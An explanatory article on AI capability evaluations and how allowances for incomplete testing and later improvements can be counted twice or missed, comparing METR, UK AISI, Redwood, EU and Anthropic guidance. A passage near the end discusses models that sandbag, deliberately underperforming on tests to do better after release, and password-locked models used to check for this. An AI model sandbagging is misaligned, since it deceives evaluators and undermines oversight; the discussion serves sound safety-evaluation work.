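# Double counting between elicitation shortfall and post-release enhancement of AI models

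## The measured score and the two allowances added to it

Before an AI model is released, its developer or an outside evaluator measures its abilities and compares the result with a level that would call for stronger safeguards. The measured score is often too low. The testers may have failed to get the model's best performance out of it (elicitation shortfall), and after release other people may find ways to make the same model perform better still (post-release enhancement). A cautious assessor adds an allowance to the score for each. When one improvement fits both descriptions, the assessor may add it twice, which is double counting, or leave it out in the belief that the other allowance covers it.

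A case from 2022 shows how hard it can be to tell an elicitation shortfall from a post-release enhancement. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested language models that were already available. They compared asking each model for an answer directly with beginning its response with "Let's think step by step", letting it continue, and then asking for the final result. Without any retraining, the added phrase raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step school word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. The wording also mattered. On MultiArith, the model scored 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" in place of the phrase and 57.5% with only "Let's think".

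The jump also appeared in older models of the same family, including the largest version of the original GPT-3 from 2020. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 stayed at around 2% with or without the phrase.

| Model (accuracy on MultiArith) | Plain question | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, largest version | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% |

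Developers now train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide that covers o3 and o4-mini, says that telling such models to "think step by step" is unnecessary. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked several models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times each. They found that the instruction raised scores by about 3% for o3-mini and o4-mini and made Gemini Flash 2.5 slightly worse.

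### Was the ability there all along?

Kojima and colleagues thought a prompt could bring out reasoning the model was already capable of, and wrote of knowledge "hidden inside LLMs". Two years later, Wang and Zhou (2024) provided better evidence for that view in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, which left the prompt unchanged. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The usual procedure, greedy decoding, picks the most likely token each time. Wang and Zhou instead forced the first token to be each of the ten most likely in turn, then decoded greedily, which gave them ten different answers to every question. Some contained worked reasoning that greedy decoding alone would never have shown. To choose among the answers, they measured the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens in the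 final answer, since this gap tended to be wide after worked reasoning. This method raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2% without any instruction to reason in steps. If the reasoning is already among the ten most likely continuations, a prompt that brings it out does little more than make it the most likely one.

PaLM-2 is a different model from GPT-3. Wang and Zhou also found such reasoning much rarer on complex artificial tasks, where they say that worked examples in the prompt play a "teaching" role. So even the best evidence that the reasoning was there all along doesn't cover every case.

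Theory supports the opposite answer. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The number of layers limits how many operations the network can do one after another before it has to commit to an answer. Written steps lift that limit, because the model reads its own intermediate results back in and gets another pass through the layers for every token. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T logic gates can solve if it writes T steps, but only a narrow class of problems suited to parallel computation if it writes none. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows only with the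 logarithm of the input length adds little power, while a number that grows in proportion to the input adds considerably more. On this account, the prompt enabled the model to do computation that the network could not have done without written steps.

Part of the advantage claimed in the proofs depends on conjectures in complexity theory that are widely believed but unproven. The theorems also concern what some transformer could compute, so they leave open whether a MultiArith problem needs more sequential computation than GPT-3's depth allows.

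Both answers are defensible because "ability" leaves the conditions unstated, and only the conditions under which the network ran had changed. Writers on evaluation use the term latent capability for something a model can do in some sense but does not show under the test as run, and the dispute is over what "in some sense" means. An easier question is whether the testers could have reached this score on the day of the assessment, with the methods and the money they said they would use. Anyone testing GPT-3 in 2020 could have typed the phrase for free, but had no published result pointing to it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) provided one in January 2022, when it reported that worked examples in the prompt bring out step-by-step reasoning. Kojima and colleagues ran their main experiments that April and May. A gain that counts as a later discovery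 for an assessor in 2020 therefore looks much more like an oversight for one in May 2022.

### What a test holds fixed

A trained model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. A checkpoint is one fixed version of those weights. The prompt is the text that goes into the model. A scaffold is the program around the model that offers it tools such as a command line, keeps a memory, and feeds results back for another turn. Changing the prompt or the scaffold does not alter the weights, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do. Fine-tuning trains the model further on far less data than the original training used. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write on one task.

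A capability evaluation tests what a model can do to judge whether it has reached a threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer or a regulator has tied to particular precautions. Every item in the previous paragraph can change the result. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly measured such effects using 195 moderately easy tasks in areas such as programming, system administration and web research. GPT-4 straight after its initial training, in a simple scaffold, solved 5%. The version OpenAI published in June 2023 solved 30% in the same scaffold. METR's staff then improved the scaffold's tools and added a second model, trained on human ratings, that picked the best of eight candidate actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, an improvement too small to be statistically significant on this task set. The budget was 500,000 tokens per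 task, by which point scores had stopped rising.

In that study, METR also tested the same GPT-4 in two open-source scaffolds adapted to its own set-up. The results were noticeably worse than with its simple scaffold, so an evaluator can unknowingly reduce a model's performance. OpenAI did some of the further training behind the rise from 5% to 30% before GPT-4 went public in March 2023, and some after, in the June update. All of this training is called "post-training" because it follows the initial training run, whether it happens before or after release.

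### The two allowances

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance out of it, by prompting, tools, fine-tuning or longer runs. The elicitation shortfall is the gap between the measured score and the best score the testers could have reached at the assessment date with stated methods and a stated budget. Some of the shortfall can have a mundane cause, such as the wording of a prompt. Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and it scored 12.7%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. With different wording to draw out the final answer, the same model scored 54.3% on the same questions. Presumably the software had been unable to read most of the answers in the lower-scoring test.

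In its guidelines for evaluators, METR calls failures of this kind spurious. They include bugs that cut off the instructions, refusals that a little fine-tuning would remove, and models that submit work unchecked with most of their budget unused. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more effort would help. METR wants evaluators to fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes, and to make a good-faith attempt at fixing real ones before counting them as failures. It describes this scheme as reasoned guesswork that it has not yet tested. The uncertainty about whether more effort would help is the reason for an allowance, an amount added to the measured score to cover one named source of error or change. The shortfall allowance covers what testers would have found with more time and ideas.

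Post-release enhancement is the further rise in a released model's best reachable score due to methods or resources that come later. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that produce such gains, from web browsing to majority voting over many answers. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. For most techniques it was more than five times as much, and for step-by-step prompting it was more than nine times on many benchmarks. Where a technique required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Because far more organisations can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one, Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for later gains with a safety buffer, so that protective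 measures start before a model reaches the level considered hazardous.

### Counting a gain twice, or not at all

Double counting means entering the same gain in both allowances. A gap is a possible gain that neither of them covers.

The 2022 experiments show how the same gain can be counted twice. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt, with their reasoning written out, raised text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 93.0%, a gain of about 75 points. Using only the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised it by 61 points. An assessor might have entered the worked examples as shortfall, since the method was already in print, and the phrase as a later enhancement. Adding both gains to the measured score of 17.7% would give 154%, but when Kojima and colleagues tried both methods together, they got 92.8%. Both methods make the model write out its reasoning, and the model benefits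 from that only once. The mistake is obvious here because a percentage cannot exceed 100. Computation-equivalents of the sort Davidson and colleagues use have no such ceiling, and neither do estimates of how long a task a model can manage, so an inflated total in those units would look ordinary.

The error can also come from combining respectable sources. METR lists step-by-step reasoning among the bare minimum that any test should include, while Davidson and colleagues list it as a post-training enhancement. Both classifications are reasonable because they serve different purposes. But if an assessor starts with a test run without step-by-step reasoning, adds a shortfall allowance based on METR's list, and then adds a typical enhancement from the Davidson survey, the estimate counts step-by-step reasoning twice.

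Gaps arise when people define each allowance narrowly and assume the other covers the rest. Suppose the shortfall allowance covers published methods that the testers could afford, and the enhancement allowance covers methods nobody has invented yet. Neither allowance covers a published method that was too expensive to try but becomes cheap two years later. Double counting makes a model look more dangerous than it is and can hold back a release unnecessarily, while a gap can let a model cross a threshold without anyone having allowed for it.

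Correlation resembles double counting but needs different handling. Double counting enters one gain twice, so one entry has to be removed. Correlated gains are distinct gains that tend to be large together, and both belong in the estimate. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting typically helps bigger models more, and the smaller versions of GPT-3 gained nothing from it. If other techniques behave the same way, which is a reasonable guess, then a big model that testers have under-elicited will also improve a lot with new methods. Correlation leaves the average total unchanged, but it makes a total far above the average more likely than it would be if the gains were independent.

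An enhancement allowance should cover what people may do with the released model, including fine-tuning it, but a newly trained base model needs its own assessment. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its comparison because it probably had a different base model, so any difference in score could not be attributed to post-training alone. The table of MultiArith scores can mislead readers in the same way. Scores rise from 3.3% at the top left to 78.7% at the bottom right, but the phrase accounts for under 16 points of that rise within the 2020 model, and the rest involves different checkpoints. Kojima and colleagues complained that there was little public information on how the training of these versions differed, so outsiders could not tell how much of the rest came from improving an old model and how much came from a new one.

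### Why the split matters in practice

The two allowances are kept separate because they call for different work. A single combined margin would be simpler, and might be enough if the only question were how high the score could eventually go. Evaluators can reduce the elicitation shortfall before release by fixing the scaffold, fine-tuning away refusals, raising the token budget or handing the model to a second team. Every point they recover moves from the allowance into the measured score. Testing today cannot recover gains from methods that do not exist yet, so the developer has to plan for them by watching what other people publish, re-testing the released model as methods improve, and keeping safeguards that it can tighten. If others already have the weights, the developer can still re-test the model and warn people, but can no longer withdraw it.

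METR's guidelines include a retrospective check for each allowance. Another team tries to beat the original testers' score by a wide margin, to find out whether those testers missed something. Someone also measures the model's performance in the future and compares it with the projection, to find out whether the forecast of later gains was accurate. An assessor who used a single combined allowance could run both checks and learn that it had been too small, but would still have to work out whether the testing or the forecasting was at fault.

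## How current guidance words the two allowances

METR has a separate retrospective check for each allowance, but its wording makes the two allowances hard to separate beforehand. In March 2024 it published guidelines for scoring a model, along with an example protocol for using the score. In the guidelines, METR aims for a score that represents what people could probably get out of the model with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". In a companion report, METR describes the protocol's safety margin as an allowance for "further post-training enhancements". The boundary between score and margin therefore depends on the word "further", and METR does not define how much enhancement is plausible.

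METR has several reasons for building some enhancement into the score. Someone may steal or download the model and then fine-tune it. If many people can use the model, some will try prompts the testers didn't think of. Outside evaluators may also suspect that the developer has trained the model to fail the particular tasks in the test. Only the last reason concerns the model as it is at the time of testing. The others concern what people will do with it later, which is also why there is an enhancement allowance.

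### What the score already includes

Evaluators can't try every plausible enhancement before a score is due, so METR has them classify the agent's failures instead. They first improve the agent (the model and its scaffold) on a set of practice tasks. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, they can stop once they have addressed the five most important causes. Then they run the agent on a separate test set, read the runs that scored below full marks, and classify what went wrong.

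Spurious failures, such as refusals, have a fix that would work on practically any set of tasks. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot them, and they should recur in the same direction. Not knowing today's date is a spurious failure because one line in every prompt would supply it, while lacking a fact that only one task needs is a real failure.

METR's third type of failure is the tradeoff, where a fix is easy for one task but might hurt performance on others. One of its examples is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but could cause careless mistakes on others. Evaluators may patch tradeoffs during the test, as they would spurious failures, or they may work on them using the practice tasks and leave any that remain on the test set uncorrected.

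The score therefore includes the gain from fixing every spurious failure the evaluators recognise, but excludes the gain from fixing any real failure that remains after their efforts. Evaluators can either correct for tradeoffs or let them stand, so two careful teams could follow the guidelines on the same model, read the same transcripts and report different scores. The team that let tradeoffs stand would need a larger margin, but METR does not tie the size of the margin to that choice.

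The scoring formula in the example protocol gives an idea of the effect of such a choice. METR (2024) groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks take 4 to 15 minutes, and each later level is four times as long as the one before. L is the sum of the average success rates on all the levels, and the agent's "horizon" in hours is H = 4^L / 60. One of METR's illustrative agents has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on levels 0 to 4 and 0 on all higher levels, which gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

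Suppose half of that agent's failures on level 3 are tradeoffs, and the evaluators patch them. Success on level 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the horizon rises to 2.4 hours. If the assessor then adds a margin from experiments on unpatched agents, and that margin includes another 0.25 for the same kind of fix, the horizon comes out at 3.4 hours. Adding a fixed amount to L multiplies H by a fixed factor, so counting this repair twice inflates the estimate by 41%, however capable the agent was at the start.

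Spurious failures can also lead to double counting. If evaluators count such a run as a success without repeating it, the "measured" score includes performance that nobody has observed, which is already a small allowance for elicitation shortfall. An assessor who sees only the final score could easily add another allowance for refusals and bugs. METR warns on the page introducing these documents that the method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. It can also underestimate a model whose limitations are easy to fix but never show up as a specific failure, for instance if some technique would improve its reasoning across the board.

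European guidance includes even more in the score. Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, finalized in July 2025, and use it to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide what the Commission calls "the most advanced models". The glossary defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model systematically, so that testers can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The definition doesn't specify by whom or by when.

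An appendix on model evaluations gives some of the detail. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios. They must also match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. Expected use includes products that the signatory has planned or is only considering. It also includes products that already use similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

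A scaffold for a product still under consideration may not exist until after release. Its effect would ordinarily be a post-release enhancement, but under the Code it belongs in the pre-release score. The requirement about misuse actors is less clear, because it could refer to what criminals can do on the day of the assessment or to what they will be able to do while the model is on the market. If the testers assume the first meaning and the people who set the margin assume the second, nobody allows for the abilities criminals gain after the assessment. If the assumptions are reversed, the assessment counts those abilities twice.

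### What the margin has to cover

METR's protocol has one adjustment step between the score and the threshold, "to account for additional scaling, elicitation or other factors". Evaluators estimate what the model could plausibly do if someone scaled it up or spent "n months" eliciting it. The start date of those months matters a good deal, because three more months of work with the methods available at the assessment would reduce the elicitation shortfall, while the same amount of work next year would also benefit from whatever people had published in the meantime. In their closing declaration, the evaluators combine the sources in the same way, attesting that their margin is enough for "more elicitation/scale/time".

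METR's protocol includes scale because it also applies to decisions to build a bigger model, and the adjustment is supposed to fit the decision. A developer about to publish the weights should allow for fine-tuning by others, while one about to train with four times the effective compute should allow for a stronger successor. (Effective compute combines the amount of computation in training with the efficiency of the methods.) This is sensible, but a margin calculated for one decision can include gains that are irrelevant to another. For example, an allowance for a successor can't be used to estimate how far the present checkpoint might improve.

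METR does separate the two sources of error in its answers to frequently asked questions, a less prominent part of its guidance. It argues that if a developer's team cannot elicit much more in a month, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But it cautions that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, or that general progress with agents may later make easy what is currently hard. The first possibility is elicitation shortfall and the second is post-release enhancement, though METR doesn't use those terms there. The adjustment step still has a single line for both.

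A trick the testers missed may also be left out of both allowances. In a footnote to the guidelines, METR accepts that a second team trying 100 strategies might find a large gain within a week. It asks evaluators only to vouch that no known approach would predictably produce such a gain, so the score does not include the missed trick. The companion report attributes the "further" enhancements to the developer's continued work before the next evaluation and to malicious or reckless outsiders. An assessor who sizes the margin by estimating what those people will invent therefore leaves out what the testers overlooked.

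Longer runs are another possible gap. METR wants a token budget worth at least twice what it would cost to pay a person for the same task. It concedes that a capable agent might still be a concern at a higher price, but in 2024 it generally didn't see agents make good use of much more computation. If a later model does, or if prices fall, the resulting gains would be outside the score, and only the words "other factors" in the adjustment would cover them.

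An allowance can also be built into the threshold without being stated. As a very conservative bound, METR suggests that a model with a measured horizon below one hour is unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe (more than 0.1%). This applies whether the developer stores the weights, deploys the model or scales it up by as much as a factor of four. Because the bound applies to the horizon as measured, the one-hour figure must already allow for later improvement. Anyone who adds a margin for later improvement to the measured horizon before comparing it with one hour counts that improvement twice.

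The EU Code lists the two sources separately. Under Measure 4.1, signatories apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk (such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment"), in the assessment itself (such as under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments), and in the effectiveness of safeguards, which attackers may get around. These all go into a single margin that must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The Code has no rule for keeping the items apart and no method for working out how large any of them should be.

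The reference to historical accuracy is useful, but it makes double counting likely. Suppose a developer's previous model turned out to score 20 points higher on a test than the pre-release assessment had found, because the testers missed 8 points and new methods added 12. If the developer enters all 20 as the historical error of its assessments and then adds a forecast of later improvements, it counts the effect of new methods twice. To avoid this, it would have to know how the 20 points split, which it can't learn from the track record alone.

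Signatories also have to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with details of the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. A developer could plausibly meet this requirement with one figure that combines both allowances. The report must also describe, at a high level, how the developer intends to develop the model further over the next six months, which the AI Office can compare with the margin. Some of those plans may not need a margin, because if a deliberate change to a model makes the report out of date, the developer has to complete a full new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The margin for later improvement then mainly has to cover what other people do with the existing version.

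### One experiment, two uses

An assessor can label the two allowances clearly and still take the numbers for both from the same experiment. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises how the institute gets the best performance out of the models it tests. Its techniques include better prompts, access to tools, agent scaffolds, and generating several answers to choose the best. Davidson and colleagues class these as post-training enhancements.

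The institute mainly wants to avoid underestimating what a model can do now. It also thinks the experiments show promise for forecasting, as a cheap "proxy for where model capabilities may head in the future". Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks after a plain prompt and 45% in a good scaffold. When the purpose is to measure what the model can do now, the 15-point difference is elicitation shortfall in the plain test. It should be counted only once, either by raising the score to 45% or by adding a shortfall allowance to the 30%.

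In a forecast, the same 15 points might indicate how much a year of progress in scaffolds will add, which would give a prediction of 60%. Whether this is double counting depends on what the forecast covers. If it covers new scaffolds that will improve on the present one by a similar amount, the assessor has used one measurement to estimate two different gains, which is not double counting. If it covers only users one day building scaffolds as good as the institute's, the 45% already includes that gain and the prediction should stay there. The number is the same in both cases, so a reader can tell them apart only if the assessor writes down which methods the forecast refers to. Even when the reuse is legitimate, an unrepresentative experiment would make both allowances wrong in the same direction.

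A third possible reading is that the forecast is about models nobody has trained yet, since the institute writes about predicting future capability levels in large language models generally. The 15 points would then belong in neither allowance for the current model.

METR openly proposes using one set of experiments for both allowances. Its preliminary work on GPT-4 agents roughly estimated what "modest additional efforts" at elicitation could achieve. METR says this research could inform the margin for further enhancements and also support very approximate estimates of a model's performance after more elicitation. The score in its guidelines, meanwhile, is supposed to reflect what "moderate" elicitation effort might reach. It is hard to see how modest effort could go beyond moderate effort, unless "additional" means that it starts where the moderate effort ended. In practice the margin ought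 to shrink as testers work harder, but METR gives no instruction to reduce it.

The AI Security Institute also uses elicitation to model attackers who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, so one model has several best reachable scores on the same day. For example, a set-up with many cooperating copies of a model might be affordable only for a well-funded group. If the testers skip it, the score for a well-funded attacker has an elicitation shortfall. For a lone criminal, the same set-up is a post-release enhancement that will become available when prices fall. An assessor who takes the shortfall allowance from one attacker and the enhancement allowance from the other may count the set-up twice.

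### Re-testing instead of forecasting

A stricter definition of capability would leave less for a margin to cover. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability as a number that "upper bounds the score that particular models will achieve" on a measure of risk in a particular deployment setting. The measure might be how many backdoors, or hidden security holes, a model inserts into a company's code per month. The developer builds a similar task, pushes performance on it as high as possible, and extrapolates from that result to the real measure.

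If the number is an upper bound, an elicitation shortfall means the bound was wrong, rather than being an amount to add afterwards. Redwood does accept some remaining underperformance, as long as a safety margin accounts for imprecise elicitation. It treats later improvement differently. The developer's red team, which plays the attackers, can stand in for lone terrorists, but Redwood doubts that any developer could find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community over the coming years.

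Redwood therefore recommends forecasting improvements and monitoring them, and concentrates on what it calls stationary deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. When scaffolds or fine-tuning methods improve, the developer repeats the evaluation. The red team should keep up with the terrorists because both can read the same publications. Under this scheme, a later method changes the deployment setting and requires a new bound, which makes it difficult to count a gain twice. Between evaluations, however, the bound omits newly published methods unless the developer has also forecast improvements. The scheme also depends on the model staying secure on the developer's servers, so it offers little to a developer who publishes the weights.

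Redwood raises another cause of low scores that a competent red team could miss: a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, and then do better once it is in use. Capability hidden this way and found after release would count as elicitation shortfall, because no new method is involved, but an allowance for what testers would have found "with more time and ideas" may be far too small to cover it. METR's check by a second team might not help, because the model could underperform for that team too. METR suggests, but does not require, that evaluators try their whole procedure on a password-locked model, which developers have trained to appear weak until it is given a password. If the procedure works, the model's final score should be the same with or without the lock. The EU Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of sandbagging but lets them choose the method.

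Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment when a model had become "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment. A fourfold increase in effective compute on tests in risky domains would meet this condition, as would six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The second criterion could apply to an existing model as well as a new one. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for estimating the effect of these methods more precisely.

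Using a six-month interval meant Anthropic didn't have to put a number on later improvement, but six months could bring a breakthrough or no notable progress. The comprehensive assessment also covered future improvement, since it was meant to establish that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

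Under that wording, the assessment covered only expected advances that many people could use. Surprising advances had to wait for the next test. The wording also excluded expected advances that only a few well-equipped groups could use, although those groups may be the most dangerous users. There was some risk of double counting as well, because anyone who added a separate forecast of enhancements to Anthropic's conclusion would have counted the expected ones again. Whether an advance was surprising would have been hard to check, since that depends on what the assessors expected, and they would have needed to write that down before the advance happened.

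The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) contain neither the six-month trigger nor an explicit allowance for incomplete elicitation. Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and describes the evidence about their capabilities, the safeguards, and its reasoning about the remaining risk. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Decisions about allowances have therefore moved from the policy to the individual reports.

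This helps anyone who later wants to trace a finding, because each Risk Report has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, which gives a regular series of dates to compare the finding with. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to retest older models with the latest methods for each report, so a report could repeat an old score under a new date. A gain from a method published between the old test and the new date would then appear to have come after the assessment, even though the assessors could have tried the method.

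The EU Code's triggers for updating a model report correspond more closely to the two allowances. A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the original justification no longer holds. One ground is a material change in the model's capabilities, for example through further post-training, additional tools or more computation when the model runs. Another is a development that materially improves evaluation methods or otherwise suggests that the old assessment was materially inaccurate. A new scaffold could easily satisfy both, because it provides tools and also reveals what the earlier test missed. This overlap doesn't affect the duty to update, since either ground is enough, but it matters when the developer sets the next margin and has to decide whether its testing or its forecast was too optimistic.

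The distinction could also affect the updates that the Code requires every six months for a company's most capable models. A developer can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not changed since the last report. If users discover that an old prompt brings out a dangerous ability, a developer who believes the ability was there all along could argue that nothing has changed, and the exemption would seem to apply. The separate ground about inaccurate assessments should still require an update, but only if somebody recognises the discovery as evidence about the old test.

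### The wordings compared

The overlaps and gaps in the table follow from the wording of each document and are not warnings that the organisations themselves give.

| Document | What the score includes | What the margin or re-test covers | Overlap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, guidelines and example protocol (2024) | Plausible enhancement; all recognised spurious failures; tradeoffs if evaluators patch them | More elicitation, scale and time, in one adjustment | Modest extra elicitation can be in both score and margin | A trick the testers missed, if the margin covers only future inventions |
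| AI Security Institute, elicitation protocol | Best performance with prompts, tools, scaffolds and choice among answers | No stated margin; the same experiments may serve as a forecast | One measured gain can supply both allowances | Methods beyond the chosen attacker's means that later become cheap |
| Redwood Research, definition of capability | An upper bound for particular models in a fixed deployment | Imprecise elicitation; forecasts and repeated evaluations handle later methods | Little, if each bound keeps to its own setting | New methods between evaluations; published weights |
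| European Commission, Code of Practice (2025) | State-of-the-art elicitation, matched to misuse actors and planned products | Later improvement and under-elicitation as separate items in one margin | Planned products; past errors that include later improvement | Future misuse actors, if testers match only present ones and the margin assumes otherwise |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 (2025) | Expected advances in widely accessible enhancements | A new assessment after six months of accumulated methods | A separate forecast would repeat the expected advances | Surprising advances before the next test; methods open only to a few |
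| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (2026) | Left to each Risk Report | A new Risk Report every three to six months | Depends on the individual report | Old scores carried forward without new elicitation |

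## What changed between the assessment and a later finding

Suppose a developer reports before release that its model solves 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, and nine months later somebody publishes a score of 55%. To find out which allowance was too small, the developer has to know where the extra 25 points came from. A new method could explain them, but the two scores may also come from different versions of the model or from different tests.

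### What can differ between two results

The model's weights can differ between the assessment and the later finding, because developers often keep training a model after release and offer the new version under the old name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in June 2023. Users can also fine-tune a model if they have the weights or access to a fine-tuning service. The method can differ too, including the prompt, the scaffold or the tools. The resources can also differ, such as the number of tokens or attempts the model gets for each task.

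Users may also find an ability that testers missed because they try more prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 brings out the ability, a team that tries 100 prompts at random has about a 1% chance of finding one that works, while users who try 100,000 between them are almost certain to. The users need no new method and no more tokens per task than the testers had.

Searching also produces false gains. If a thousand people each try a different prompt on the same 20 tasks, and every prompt gives the model a 50% chance of solving each task, the best score will most likely be 17 out of 20. On fresh tasks, the same prompt would score about 10. People publish their best results more readily than their average ones, so it makes sense to try to reproduce a surprising score before looking for its cause.

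Finally, the test itself may differ because someone replaced or corrected some of the tasks, or changed the rule for what counts as a success.

| What differs | Where the gain belongs |
|---|---|
| Weights, after more training by the developer | In neither allowance if the developer assesses the new version separately; otherwise enhancement |
| Weights, after fine-tuning by others | Shortfall if the testers could have done the same on the day; otherwise enhancement |
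| Prompt, scaffold or tools | Shortfall if the method was available on the day; otherwise enhancement |
| Tokens or attempts | Shortfall up to the budget the assessor stated; enhancement beyond it |
| Amount of searching | Shortfall up to the effort the assessor stated; enhancement beyond it |
| Tasks or scoring | In neither allowance; the assessor should correct the score |

One improvement can fall under several of these rows. For example, METR added a second model to its GPT-4 agent to choose between actions. This was a change of method, but it also involved new weights, because the second model was a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4. The agent also used roughly twice as many tokens for the same number of steps, because every token had to pass through both models. METR reported all of this as one improvement, which is reasonable for showing how good the agent can get, but less helpful for working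 out what would happen if tokens became cheaper.

### Running old and new methods on old and new checkpoints

If both the checkpoint and the method have changed, an evaluator can separate their effects by testing all four combinations, with the same tasks, scoring rule and token budget each time. Here is an invented example:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 20% | 35% |
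| New checkpoint | 30% | 65% |

The assessment gave the score at the top left, and the later finding is at the bottom right, so the total gain is 45 points. Write S00 for the score with the old checkpoint and the old method, S10 for the new checkpoint with the old method, S01 for the old checkpoint with the new method, and S11 for both changes together. Then:

S11 − S00 = (S10 − S00) + (S01 − S00) + (S11 − S10 − S01 + S00)

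The first bracket is the checkpoint effect, 10 points. The second is the method effect, 15 points. The last is the interaction, 20 points, which is the part of the gain that appears only when both changes are present. Such an interaction might occur if the new method were a scaffold with many tools and the developer had trained the new checkpoint to use tools.

An evaluator who has only three of the four scores will unknowingly attribute the interaction to one of the two changes. Swapping the checkpoint first and then the method takes the score from 20% to 30% to 65%, so the method seems to add 35 points. Swapping the method first takes the score from 20% to 35% to 65%, so the method seems to add only 15.

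A common remedy is to average each change's contribution over the two orders, which gives the checkpoint 20 points and the method 25. This average, which economists call the Shapley value, treats both changes alike and adds up to the right total. However, it splits the interaction in half, and the four scores give no reason to prefer that split to any other.

The average is usually the wrong number for the allowances. An assessor who released the old checkpoint wants to know how much the new method adds to that checkpoint, which is 15 points. Entering the average of 25 would overstate that gain by 10 points. An assessor who tested the new checkpoint with the old method missed 35 points, so the average would be 10 points too low. The average may still be a fair summary in a history of progress.

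Whether the two changes interact can depend on the units. Suppose the four results are time horizons of 1 hour with neither change, 2 hours with the new checkpoint, 3 hours with the new method and 6 hours with both. In hours, the changes add 1 and 2 separately but 5 together, so the interaction is 2 hours. In multiples, the new checkpoint doubles the horizon with either method and the new method triples it with either checkpoint, so there is no interaction to divide.

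The four-cell re-test also needs a lot of data. With 100 tasks in each cell and scores near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points for each score, 7 for the difference between two independent scores, and 10 for the interaction, which draws on all four. An interaction of 20 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. Using the same tasks in every cell helps, because differences in their difficulty partly cancel, but the interaction remains harder to measure than either effect. Separating all five causes in the same way would take 32 cells and leave 120 possible orders for the causes. In practice, an evaluator has to hold most factors fixed and run the re-test before the developer withdraws the old checkpoint.

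In METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training raised the score from 5% to 30%, and METR's scaffolds then raised it to 38%. This was a single path through the grid. METR made the scaffold improvements only on the last of the three GPT-4 checkpoints, so nobody knows how much the best scaffold would have helped the raw model. If it had not helped at all, the last 8 points would all be interaction between post-training and scaffolding. The 8 points are still an estimate of how much METR's scaffolds added to the June 2023 checkpoint, although the improvement is not statistically significant.

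The larger step, from 5% to 30%, is also only partly a checkpoint effect. The raw model needed an adjusted prompt with a demonstration of how an agent behaves, and METR spent only a day or two on improving it. More effort would probably have raised the 5% and narrowed the gap. METR also selected some groups of tasks because an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one of them, which may exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. The 8 points, however, may be too low, because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service and left many obvious techniques untried. METR tentatively concluded that making a model dramatically more capable is not easy once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

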